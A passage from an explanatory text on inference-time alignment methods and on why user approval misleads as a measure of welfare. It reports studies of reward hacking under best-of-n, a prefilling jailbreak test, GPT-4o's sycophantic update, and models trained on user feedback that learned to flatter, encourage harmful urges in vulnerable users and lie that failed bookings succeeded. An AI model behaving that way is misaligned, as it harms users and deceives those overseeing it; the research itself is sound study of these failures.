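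Most of the gain therefore comes from the content of the criticism. B may be very unlikely after the user's message alone but quite likely after the sentence "The draft never considers the heart," so revision can reach answers that repeated sampling would rarely find. Revision fails when the critic misses the same danger as the writer, and it can also make a good draft worse. This critic sends back one good draft in ten, and a fifth of the rewrites are worse than B.

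### Best-of-n and coverage

In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n separate answers to the same question, the evaluator scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. With a perfect evaluator, it returns B whenever at least one of the samples is B. For four samples, the probability is

$$1-0.75^4=0.68.$$

The system returns A only if all four samples are A, which happens 24% of the time, and it returns C 8% of the time. Expected welfare is +0.44, and it would be +0.99 with 16 samples. Adding the triage-nurse line to the prompt helps even more, because four samples then include a B 99.7% of the time.

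Selection moves the system away from the reference model, and there is a simple limit on how far. Rank all the answers the model could write by their scores, and give each a position $u$ between 0 and 1, so that a random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere. The best of $n$ random positions has the density $nu^{n-1}$, whereas a single random answer has a density of 1. The KL divergence between the two is

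$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This is an upper bound because the divergence is smaller when many answers share a score. For four samples the bound is 0.64, while the actual divergence in the chest case is 0.46. The tilted distribution with the same expected welfare has the smallest divergence possible at that expected welfare, which is also 0.46 to two decimal places. The bound grows slowly, to 1.84 for 16 samples and 3.17 for 64.

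This depends on coverage, the probability that the reference model already gives to good answers. Suppose the model writes B only once in a thousand answers. Four samples then have a 0.4% chance of including it. A 50% chance of including it takes about 693 samples, and a 95% chance takes almost 3,000. Even a perfect evaluator can't improve these odds, because the system can return only what the model has written.

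Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure coverage with the coefficient

$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^+(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{p^+(y\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where $p^+$ is some better policy that the system tries to match. If $p^+$ always gives B, the coefficient is one divided by B's probability under the reference model. That is 4 in the original case and 1,000 when B is rare, so a larger coefficient means worse coverage.

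Poor coverage also hides an evaluator's mistakes. Developers usually test an evaluator on answers from the reference model. Suppose it scores A and C correctly but rates B two points too low, no higher than A. Its mean squared error is 1 in the original case, which any test would reveal. When B is rare, the error is 0.004, and the evaluator looks nearly perfect. Huang and colleagues prove that no method that samples and scores answers can escape this problem, however much computation it uses. For any such method, there are cases in which it falls short of the better policy by at least

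$$\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\varepsilon^2$ is the evaluator's mean squared error. With a coefficient of 1,000 and an error of 0.004, the shortfall is half a point of welfare.

### When more samples make answers worse

Real evaluators make mistakes, and best-of-n tends to select the answers they overrate. Suppose the model also writes a fourth kind of answer, D, 1% of the time, and refuses 4% of the time instead of 5%. D says in confident clinical language that the tightness is muscular and that the user can skip the doctor. Its true welfare is −3. The evaluator scores A, B and C correctly but gives D +2, the highest score of any answer.

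| Samples | Probability of returning D | Average score from the evaluator | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.43 | −0.48 |
| 4 | 0.04 | +0.50 | +0.30 |
| 9 | 0.09 | +0.98 | +0.55 |
| 16 | 0.15 | +1.14 | +0.39 |
| 64 | 0.47 | +1.47 | −0.90 |

This evaluator judges 99 of every 100 answers correctly. Expected welfare still peaks at nine samples, then falls while the score keeps rising. With 46 or more samples, users would be better off with a single unselected answer. This is over-optimisation, which means raising an imperfect score so far that the quantity it is meant to measure gets worse.

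In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare reward hacking to the winner's curse in auctions. Just as the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value, the evaluator has often overrated the answer with the highest score.

Huang and colleagues cite several earlier reports of this pattern, including work that Gao and colleagues first published in 2022. They also reproduced it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell as the number of samples grew. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) found the same on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. As the number of samples increased from 2 to 48, accuracy rose and then fell, but the reward model's average score kept rising, so a developer who watched only the score would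 have missed the decline.

Huang and colleagues explain the peak with an upper bound on the shortfall that has two terms. The first shrinks roughly as $C/n$, because more samples are more likely to include a good answer. The second grows as $\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$, because more samples also turn up more of the rare answers that the evaluator gets wrong. The best number of samples depends on coverage ($C$) and the evaluator's error ($\varepsilon$), which differ from question to question, so a developer may be unable to tell when to stop sampling.

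Khalaf and colleagues go further with a theorem that, as selection gets stronger in best-of-n and similar methods, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. They claim this for every bounded true reward, which seems too general. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 is of a new kind, E, which replaces some of the D answers. The evaluator ranks E above everything else, and E has a true welfare of +1. Expected welfare then peaks at about nine samples, drops below −2 by a thousand and climbs back to almost +1 by 100,000, so it changes direction twice. Few developers will draw 100,000 samples, so the first peak is the one that matters in practice. Still, the true reward may not have a single peak, and it may never fall. Khalaf and colleagues also list cases in which it improves throughout or gets worse from the start.

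### Hedging against the evaluator's errors

One hedge is soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of the scaled scores, instead of always taking the top answer. As n grows, its output distribution approaches the tilted distribution. In the example with answer D and $\beta=1$, the tilted distribution gives D a probability of 0.07, and expected welfare is +0.19. This is well below the +0.55 from ordinary selection among nine samples, but expected welfare doesn't collapse as n grows.

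Soft best-of-n has two settings, the number of samples and the scale of the scores. Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, which has only one. The system sets the number of samples to one plus a Poisson variable and returns the highest-scoring answer. If the scores are uniformly distributed, the result's divergence is within 0.007 of that of the tilted distribution with the same average score. This is useful because nobody can sample exactly from the tilted distribution of a real language model.

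Khalaf and colleagues also describe HedgeTune, an algorithm that looks for the setting at which the true reward peaks. It requires a set of answers with both the evaluator's scores and the true scores. A developer can get true scores for mathematics problems by checking the solutions, but lacks them for user welfare.

Huang and colleagues offer a different hedge, which they call inference-time pessimism. It multiplies each answer's reference probability by

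$$\max\left\{\frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta},\,0\right\},$$

where $\hat r$ is the evaluator's score and $\lambda$ is a cut-off that makes the probabilities sum to one. The multiplier grows in a straight line with the score, whereas the tilted distribution's multiplier grows exponentially, so a rare answer with an inflated score gains much less. With $\beta=0.5$ in the example, A drops out, B gets a probability of 0.88 and D only 0.055, for an expected welfare of +0.72. The tilted distribution with the same $\beta$ gives D a probability of 0.22 and an expected welfare of +0.05.

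The system estimates the cut-off from a batch of samples, then draws more answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier. Drawing more samples may lower the result from an early high, but not below a fixed floor. The guarantee also improves faster than best-of-n's as evaluators get better. If the evaluator's typical error falls by a factor of 1,000, the guaranteed limit on the shortfall falls by about the same factor, compared with 100 for best-of-n. The developer still has to choose $\beta$ without knowing the coverage or the evaluator's error. On GSM8K, the method kept its accuracy as the number of samples increased, while best-of-n lost some.

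### Scoring unfinished text

Best-of-n spends most of its computation on complete answers that the system then throws away. Token-level guidance acts earlier. At each step, the model proposes likely next tokens, an evaluator estimates where each would lead, and the system samples from probabilities proportional to the exponential of

$$\log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid s)+\frac{1}{\beta}V(s\oplus y).$$

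Here $s$ is the text so far, $y$ is a candidate token, and $V$ is an estimate of the score the finished answer will get. If $V$ were the exact soft value, this procedure would sample from the tilted distribution.

An evaluator that works well on finished answers may do badly on unfinished ones. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called ARGS, which applies an ordinary reward model directly to unfinished text. On 100 general requests, ARGS lowered the average score of a small Qwen3 model from 1.81 to −9.57. Guidance from a value model trained on partial answers raised the average score to 5.53.

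Training such a model is difficult because only finished answers have scores. Earlier methods taught the model to predict the final score at every token, which led it to give nearly the same value throughout an answer. Hu and colleagues required only that its average prediction over the answer match the final score. They then inserted the words "Banana elephant purple" halfway through answers. The new model's values for those words were 4.8 standard deviations lower than for the rest of the text, compared with 1.3 for a model trained the earlier way.

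A value estimate also depends on which model is assumed to finish the text. In the earlier two-token example, a value based on the unguided model's continuations did not favour b, although a guided model would nearly always continue it well. *MAVIS* (Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) fixes this by training a value model on the unguided model's answers, using it to guide new answers, training again on those, and so on. With a penalty for drift added to the two-token example, b already gets its correct value and probability in the second round.

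MAVIS also keeps a separate small value model for each objective and adds up their estimates using weights the user chooses at run time. One model could score immediate comfort and another long-term health, and the user could change the balance between them without any retraining. A user who gives comfort all the weight will probably get answer A.

Models built for other purposes can serve as the evaluator. In *W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two versions of a small model, from before and after preference training, guide a larger frozen model. The score of an unfinished answer is its log-probability under the preference-trained version minus its log-probability under the untrained version. A reward based on log-probability alone favours whatever people commonly write. The subtraction cancels much of this effect and leaves mainly what preference training added to the small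 model. The system explores several continuations as a search tree, keeps the most promising branches and then rescores the complete answers. On a summarisation task, this raised the average score of Llama3-8B from 1.89 to 2.19.

### Intervening at a few tokens

In Hu and colleagues' set-up, a value model as large as the generator scores ten candidates at each step, so guiding every token takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary generation. They therefore intervene only where the generator is uncertain, which they measure by the entropy of its next-token distribution. After "You should", for instance, "relax" and "see" may both be likely, and the choice between them may determine what advice the user gets. After "see a", the word "doctor" is predictable enough that the generator needs no guidance.

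Steering about 20% of tokens was enough to match best-of-8, using roughly twice the computation of an ordinary answer instead of eight times. Steering between 20% and 80% of tokens gave the best results, and steering more sometimes made answers worse. When Hu and colleagues combined sparse steering with best-of-n, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights reached the same quality in 10.7 seconds of sampling time instead of 58.5. Memory use roughly doubled because the value model has to run alongside the generator.

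The reward model that scored most of these results comes from the same series as the one that trained the value models, so the two may share errors. A smaller check with GPT-4o as the judge showed similar trends. On a ten-point scale for general requests, the Qwen3 base model with 4 billion weights scored 7.17 without steering and 7.69 with it, about level with the developer's post-trained version at 7.62. Steering raised the score of a Llama base model with 3 billion weights from 3.99 to 6.25, still short of the post-trained version's 7.37. The Llama model's unsteered text was repetitive and often echoed the question, and better choices at a few tokens could not fully repair that. Uncertainty is also an imperfect guide to where intervention matters. A model that confidently writes "This is only stress" has low entropy where the user most needs the evaluator to intervene.

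Lin and Zhang also intervene at uncertain tokens, but they try not to be limited to the candidates the generator proposes. Because a reward model is a network, a developer can use the gradient of its score to estimate how the score would change if a different token stood at a given position. At each uncertain point, the system inserts the token with the largest estimated improvement, even if the generator would rarely have chosen it, and the generator continues from there. The system repeats this several times for each passage and keeps the highest-scoring version. In the case where B has a probability of 0.001, inserting "However" might be enough to lead the generator to recommend a check.

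In the first test on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the attacker wrote the opening of a compliant reply to a harmful request, and the model had to continue from it.

| Measure | Unaided model | Best-of-64 | Gradient guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 54.0% | 34.3% | 26.2% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0% | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| Accuracy on MMLU-Pro | 44.1% | 52.5% | 54.0% |
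| Minutes for 100 MMLU-Pro answers | not reported | 1,293 | 367 |

The gradient itself seems to matter for safety. When Lin and Zhang took the candidates from the generator but kept the rest of the method, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 26% to 38%. Gradient guidance took 252 minutes per 100 short conversational answers, compared with 201 for best-of-64. The gains were also much smaller on a model with 3 billion weights. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 44.6% with gradient guidance and 44.2% with best-of-64, a difference well within the variation between runs.

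Using gradients eases the coverage problem by making the method depend more on the evaluator. The method resisted over-optimisation in Lin and Zhang's tests, perhaps because it compared fewer than ten versions of each passage. If the reward model overrates D, though, its gradient may point towards D.

### Reshaping the score

Even a correct score can have too little effect when the penalty for drift is high. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a political question with a left-leaning reply 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning reply at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With $\beta=1$, the tilted distribution gives the neutral reply a probability of only 23%. If the developer reports scores of 0 and 3 instead, that probability rises to 69%, and the user's expected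 value rises from 1.23 to 1.69.

Wang and colleagues prove that if scores must stay between zero and some cap, the best such distortion gives the cap to every answer above a threshold and zero to every answer below it. The threshold must equal the average value users receive once the system is using the distorted scores, so it differs for each question. The developer can estimate it from a handful of sampled answers. In experiments, they used a smoothed version because a hard threshold lets tiny changes in the original score flip the result.

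Much of the gain in the political example comes from stretching the scores, which a developer could also do by lowering $\beta$ to one third. In the chest case, the best threshold without stretching raises expected welfare only from +0.43 to +0.44. This uses $\beta=1$ and a cap of 2, which matches the original spread from −1 to +1. A cap of 4 raises expected welfare to +0.90, but halving $\beta$ with the original scores gives nearly as much, +0.88.

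Shaping may matter more when answers differ by degrees. Even after Wang and colleagues tuned $\beta$ for the unshaped methods, shaping raised the average reward in all six comparisons, for example from 3.26 to 3.40 and from 2.97 to 3.29. The same reward model guided the answers and scored them. GPT-4, as a separate judge, rated the answers produced with shaping as good as or better than those produced without it 67% of the time. Finding the threshold adds about 0.03 seconds to a 128-token answer, which is negligible because guided generation already takes 14 seconds per answer on average.

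### Steering internal activity

Activation steering leaves the prompt and the list of candidates alone and changes the numbers that pass between the network's layers. A developer can run the model on careful replies and on casual ones, record the internal activity at some layer, and subtract the average for the casual replies from the average for the careful ones. The difference is a direction $v$. While the model answers a user, the system replaces the activity $h$ at that layer with

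$$h'=h+\alpha v,$$

and the number $\alpha$ sets the strength. The later layers then compute token probabilities from the altered activity.

This adds hardly any delay, but the evaluation took place earlier, when the developer sorted the replies. The direction may also capture something other than the intended quality. If careful replies tend to be long and formal, steering may give the user a long, formal version of answer A. If $\alpha$ is too large, the activity moves outside the range the later layers learned to handle, and the text becomes incoherent. Some recent methods that Lin and Zhang describe bring back some evaluation of the individual answer by intervening only when a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activity, detects a likely error or falsehood.

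The difference between activation steering and changing the weights can also be small. Adding the same vector at every token has the same effect as adding a constant term to the steered layer, and a developer could store that constant with the model's weights.

### Compared with training the weights

Training the score into the weights and guiding a frozen model both approximate the same tilted distribution. If both approximations were exact, nobody could tell from the answers which method a developer had used.

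Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation once, during training, and afterwards each answer takes a single generation. Best-of-8 takes about eight times as much computation for every answer. Run-time evaluation therefore makes most sense for developers who serve few users, want to change the score often, or cannot retrain the model. Someone usually still has to train the evaluator. Hu and colleagues used about 117,000 scored answers and a few hours on one processor for each value model.

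Coverage limits both approaches, since reinforcement learning cannot reinforce an answer that never appears. But training can build on rare successes across many similar questions, whereas best-of-n samples from the same unchanged model for every question. Suppose the model initially gives B a probability of 0.001, A 0.949 and C 0.05. If training applies the tilt with $\beta=1$ five times, using the previous model as the reference each time, the probability of B rises to 0.72. Best-of-n would need nearly 1,300 samples per question to match that. Repeating the tilt also amplifies the evaluator's errors, so training, too, needs protection against over-optimisation.

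If the evaluator fails, or someone copies the frozen model and runs it alone, 70% of the answers will again recommend only breathing exercises. A trained model would go on giving B, but this persistence is a drawback when the evaluator was wrong. If a developer discovers that the evaluator overrates D and replaces it, the frozen system improves from the next answer, while a trained model keeps favouring D until someone retrains it. Many developers combine the approaches. Huang and colleagues note that best-of-n and similar methods are widely used in post-training leading models, and fine-tuning on the selected answers moves the evaluator's judgement into the weights.

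The generator needs no new objective. It can keep predicting text, and a perfect evaluator will still raise expected welfare to +0.44 by choosing among four of its answers. But the evaluator adds an objective to the system as a whole. In most of these experiments, the evaluators were reward models trained on comparisons in which people or other models judged which answer was better by reading them. A system that uses such an evaluator selects for whatever those comparisons favoured.

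## Why user approval is a poor measure of user welfare

Comparisons between two answers are easy to collect, but raters don't know how either answer would affect the person who asked. A reward model trained on these comparisons therefore measures approval, and a system that maximises the reward model's score can leave users worse off than one with no added objective.

### From comparisons to a score

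The usual method assumes that every answer $y$ to a question $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that raters choose more predictably when the gap between two scores is larger. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of such choices, a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

$$\sigma\left(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\right),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If a reward model gives two answers equal scores, the predicted probability that a rater prefers either one is 50%. If one answer scores a point higher, the probability that the rater prefers it is 73%, and a two-point gap raises this to 88%. The developer fits the model by adjusting its weights to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only the gaps between scores affect these probabilities, so two harmful answers can receive the same scores as two helpful ones.

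In the chest-tightness case, suppose that raters prefer A (exercises only) to B (exercises and a medical check) 73% of the time, B to C (refusal) 73% of the time, and A to C 88% of the time. Scores of +1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C reproduce these percentages. Even careful raters could prefer A, because it does what the user asked and alarms nobody.

Putting these scores into the combined objective with $\beta=1$ raises the probability of A from 70% to 88% and lowers expected welfare from −0.45 to −0.76. Halving $\beta$ to 0.5 lowers expected welfare further, to −0.91, whereas the same change raised it to +0.88 when the score was welfare. Best-of-4 selection by approval returns A 99% of the time, which gives an expected welfare of −0.98.

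The reward model in this example already predicts the raters' choices exactly, so neither more comparisons nor a larger reward model would help. With answer D, the evaluator overrated a rare kind of answer and moderate selection still did some good, but here any increase in selection for a high score makes users worse off on average.

Approval is still some evidence of welfare. The raters correctly ranked B above the refusal, and they would presumably reject an answer that was unreadable or off topic. Approval and welfare tend to agree when a rater can see everything that matters on the page, but they diverge when the effects arrive later or depend on facts the rater doesn't have.

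A reward model returns a single number, so a developer may not know which qualities of an answer raise the score. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) describes a way to find out. The method saves copies of a model at intervals during training and uses another language model to describe in plain words how the answers are changing. It keeps the descriptions that best account for the reward, such as conciseness in summaries. A handful of descriptions captured over 90% of the behaviour of several open reward models, and in one safety test they showed that the model was becoming more likely to discuss illegal acts. A developer could use this method to learn that reassuring answers score higher, but would still have to work out whether reassurance is good for users.

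### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that gave user approval more influence over GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users excessively or flattered them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

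OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The chest case shows how this weakening could happen. Suppose the primary signal is a perfect welfare score, which at $\beta=1$ gives an expected welfare of +0.43. Expected welfare falls to +0.11 if approval makes up a quarter of the total score, and to −0.25 if it makes up half. The primary signal is as accurate as before, but it no longer outweighs the users' liking for A.

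Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no release test for sycophancy and decided to launch because of the positive signals from users. It later called this decision "the wrong call". The users' feedback was very unlikely to reveal the sycophancy, because both the feedback and the new training signal measured user approval.

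This account is weaker evidence than an experiment because OpenAI gave no figures, called its explanation an early assessment, and did not separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of changes to memory and training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

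### Agreeable answers and the people who get them

Controlled experiments show that people rate agreeable answers more highly, and that these answers change what people intend to do. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The community had ruled against the poster in every case, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

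The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had set up the chatbot either to endorse the user's actions, about as often as commercial models do, or not to. The table gives the effect of the agreeable version, in points on a seven-point scale.

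| Measure | First imagined conflict study | Second imagined conflict study | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

A developer who trained a model on the measure in the third row would lower the one in the second. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received the disapproving version, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the agreeable one. One likely reason is that the agreeable answers mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

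In the second experiment, all participants read replies written by AI, but the researchers told some of them that a person had written the replies. People who believed that the replies came from an AI trusted them less and rated them lower, but were influenced just as much. A warm, human-sounding style made no significant difference to participants' judgements either.

The experiments measured what people intended to do right after reading an answer, not what later happened to their relationships. They also had no neutral version because, Cheng and colleagues explain, readers often took supposedly neutral replies as support. Part of each difference could therefore come from the effect of disapproval. An apology is also partly for the other person's benefit, and some users may be better off not repairing a relationship, so the experiments are better evidence about consequences in general than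 about the user's own welfare.

People can rate advice highly without being much influenced by it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the three conditions. Approval was therefore a poor guide to whether the advice changed participants' decisions, and so to whether it helped them.

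### Training on users' ratings

A model trained on ratings can learn worse habits than agreeing with users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked with another language model playing the user, which gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training made the well-rated answers more likely. The researchers repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

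The researchers chose four settings in which they expected problems. In a therapy-like chat, users wanted support for harmful urges, and the model learned to encourage those urges. In political conversations, the model learned to agree more and more strongly with users, however extreme their views. When users were undecided about something harmful, such as whether to try smoking, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks, because the simulated users who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. In the fourth setting, users wanted to book a trip but could not see that the booking tool had failed. They disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim success or to raise doubts about the trip.

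At first, all the simulated users rewarded such behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, giving them backgrounds that suggested gullibility or dependence on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage their harmful behaviour, while treating the other 98% appropriately. The effect showed little sign of weakening at smaller percentages.

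The other users don't protect the susceptible ones, because the combined objective applies to each question separately. If the context reveals who is asking, the model can give each group whatever that group rewards. This also makes the harm hard to find. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Two attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding conversations from safety datasets improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more in some settings. In the booking setting, the trained model stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded but learned to steer users away from booking at all.

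The experiment used simulated users, and some of their ratings were unrealistic by design. It shows what training can do when a few people reward harmful answers, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to exploit individually, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer. That advantage disappears when a developer trains on ratings from the users themselves.

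*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, from 12 to 19 December 2025. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Roughly one in 1,300 had the potential to severely distort the user's picture of reality, though actual harm was rarer. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with this potential.

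These conversations are rare in software development, which made up about 40% of use, and more common in a few personal domains with much less traffic. An average rating over all conversations would therefore barely change if the vulnerable users were treated badly, even if they all rated honestly.

### Trials that measured well-being

The most direct way to find out whether advice helps is to check later how people are doing. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) did this in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, a randomised trial for the UK government's AI Security Institute with a representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain. Participants discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, and 75% later reported following its advice. In an automated check, the advice rarely violated good safety practice.

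At a follow-up two to three weeks later, the advice had not improved participants' well-being compared with casual conversation. Acting on advice is a stronger sign of approval than a thumbs-up because it takes effort and may require sacrifice. A developer who counted followed advice as success would have recorded a 75% success rate despite the lack of lasting benefit.

The advice may still have helped some people and harmed others, and 20 minutes is a short exposure. Participants may also have misreported whether they followed the advice. A trial of this size can detect a typical effect but would miss rare, serious harm. If advice seriously harmed one person in a thousand, it would affect only about two of the 2,302 participants. Yet in one version of the chest case, answer A scores low entirely because of the few users with a heart problem.

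Some effects of chatbots appear only after repeated use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week randomised trial that varied how people interacted with a chatbot and what they talked about. The trial measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Some earlier studies had linked even brief chatbot use to reduced loneliness, and others had found harmful dependence on companion chatbots. A lonely user might therefore rate every conversation highly during a month in which they stopped calling their friends.

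The amount of use is no better than approval as a measure of welfare. People may return often because a chatbot helps them or because they have come to depend on it. According to the paper on the four-week trial, heavy use alone can't explain the effects on people's lives.

Ratings can also change for reasons unrelated to the quality of an answer. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 992 people talked to a language model about relationships every day for five days. Only some used a version that had information about them from a survey or earlier sessions. Repeated exposure affected how competent, useful and close the model seemed more than personalisation did. A reward model trained on ratings from both new and regular users may treat differences caused by familiarity as differences in answer quality.

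A later measurement also needs a comparison group. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial of whether a well-being chatbot raised college students' well-being or protected them from a decline. Suppose a student's well-being falls by one point during exam season but would have fallen by two without the chatbot. The chatbot has helped, but the student feels worse than before and may rate it poorly.

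### When users disagree

Comparisons lose information even if every user knows exactly what is good for them. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and each user then chooses $y$ over $y'$ with probability

$$\sigma\left(k\left[u(y)-u(y')\right]\right).$$

The number $k$ determines how reliably people choose the answer that is better for them.

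Suppose $k=5$ and 91% of the people who send the chest message have no heart problem. For them, A has a utility of 0.04 and B has a utility of 0, because mentioning doctors undoes the benefit of the exercises. For the other 9%, B has a utility of 1 and A has a utility of 0. B's average utility is 0.09, about two and a half times A's 0.036. But A wins 50.1% of the comparisons, so a reward model gives A the higher score.

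A user with a heart problem has 25 times as much at stake as a user without one. Users with a heart problem choose B 99.3% of the time, while the others choose A 55% of the time. The first rate is only about ten times as far from 50% as the second, because a choice rate can't exceed 100%, however much is at stake.

Gölz and colleagues define the distortion of a training method as a ratio in the worst case:

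$$\max\ \frac{\text{best average utility of any permitted policy}}{\text{average utility of the trained policy}}.$$

The maximum is taken over all populations of users, reference models and limits on divergence from the reference model. A distortion of 1 would mean that training always finds the best policy within the divergence limit, and a distortion of 2 would mean that it may achieve only half the highest average possible within that limit. The definition assumes an unlimited number of comparisons, so it excludes errors from small samples.

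If each user makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}.$$

The proof uses a population much like the one above, balanced so that votes split evenly between any two answers. One answer has a far higher average utility than the rest, but no method can identify it from the votes. For standard methods, the limit remains even if each user makes several comparisons.

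Reinforcement learning from human feedback does worse than this minimum. Without a limit on drift, its distortion can reach about $k$ or more when $k$ is large, but it can't exceed the square of the minimum.

| $k$ | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest possible guarantee | Upper bound for reinforcement learning from human feedback, without a drift limit |
|---|---|---|---|
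| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Counterintuitively, the bounds get worse as people choose more reliably. Hesitation shows that little is at stake, and that information is lost when someone always picks the better answer, whether the stakes are trivial or serious.

A limit on drift can make the problem much worse. Suppose again that $k=5$. For 97% of users, answer c is worth 1, a is worth 0.2 and b is worth nothing. For the other 3%, b is worth 1 and a and c are worth nothing. Raters nearly always compare a or b with c. Answer b beats c 3.6% of the time and a beats c 3.2% of the time, so b gets a higher score than a.

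This would be harmless if the model could give c. But if the reference model almost never writes c, the limit may leave the model to choose between a and b. It then gives b, which has an average utility of 0.03, instead of a, which has 0.19. Gölz and colleagues prove that this kind of distortion can grow exponentially with $k$. If the developer chooses the comparison pairs in certain uneven ways, the distortion has no bound in terms of $k$.

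An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback guarantees the smallest possible worst-case loss of user welfare, with or without a drift limit. It looks for a distribution over answers that no other permitted distribution would beat on average in comparisons, rather than giving each answer a single score. This avoids the bad choice of b, but it can't recover information missing from the votes, so it would also choose A in the two-answer example.

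Information about the user can help. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning so that one system can serve many overlapping groups. The method guarantees each group the same minimum and does better for groups whose members mostly want the same answer. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, using only one simulated comparison per person, distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. These figures also suggest that real losses, at least for coffee, may be much smaller than the worst case. In the chest case, the useful group would be people with a heart problem, and many of them don't know they have one.

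### Are people the best judges of their own good?

A strong objection is that people are the best judges of their own good, and that developers should not replace users' ratings with a theory of welfare. Users know things about their own aims and tolerance for risk that no reward model captures. OpenAI also still considers thumbs-down ratings useful because they usually mean that something went wrong.

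But an immediate rating records what someone thinks of a text before they know its consequences, and that person is often not the user. Such a rating is not a person's judgement of their own good. A user who prefers A to B does not know that they may be choosing ten calmer minutes over treatment for a heart problem, so their preference does not show that they would accept that trade. Desire theorists who appeal to what people would want if fully informed also distinguish informed preferences from uninformed ones. If people are the best judges of how their lives go, it makes sense to ask them again once they know more, which is the idea behind hindsight feedback.

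Users who died or gave up on the product will not answer the later question. The question also has to measure how much better or worse off people are, because a yes-or-no question, like the simple outcome labels, would favour advice that helps most users slightly and harms a few badly.

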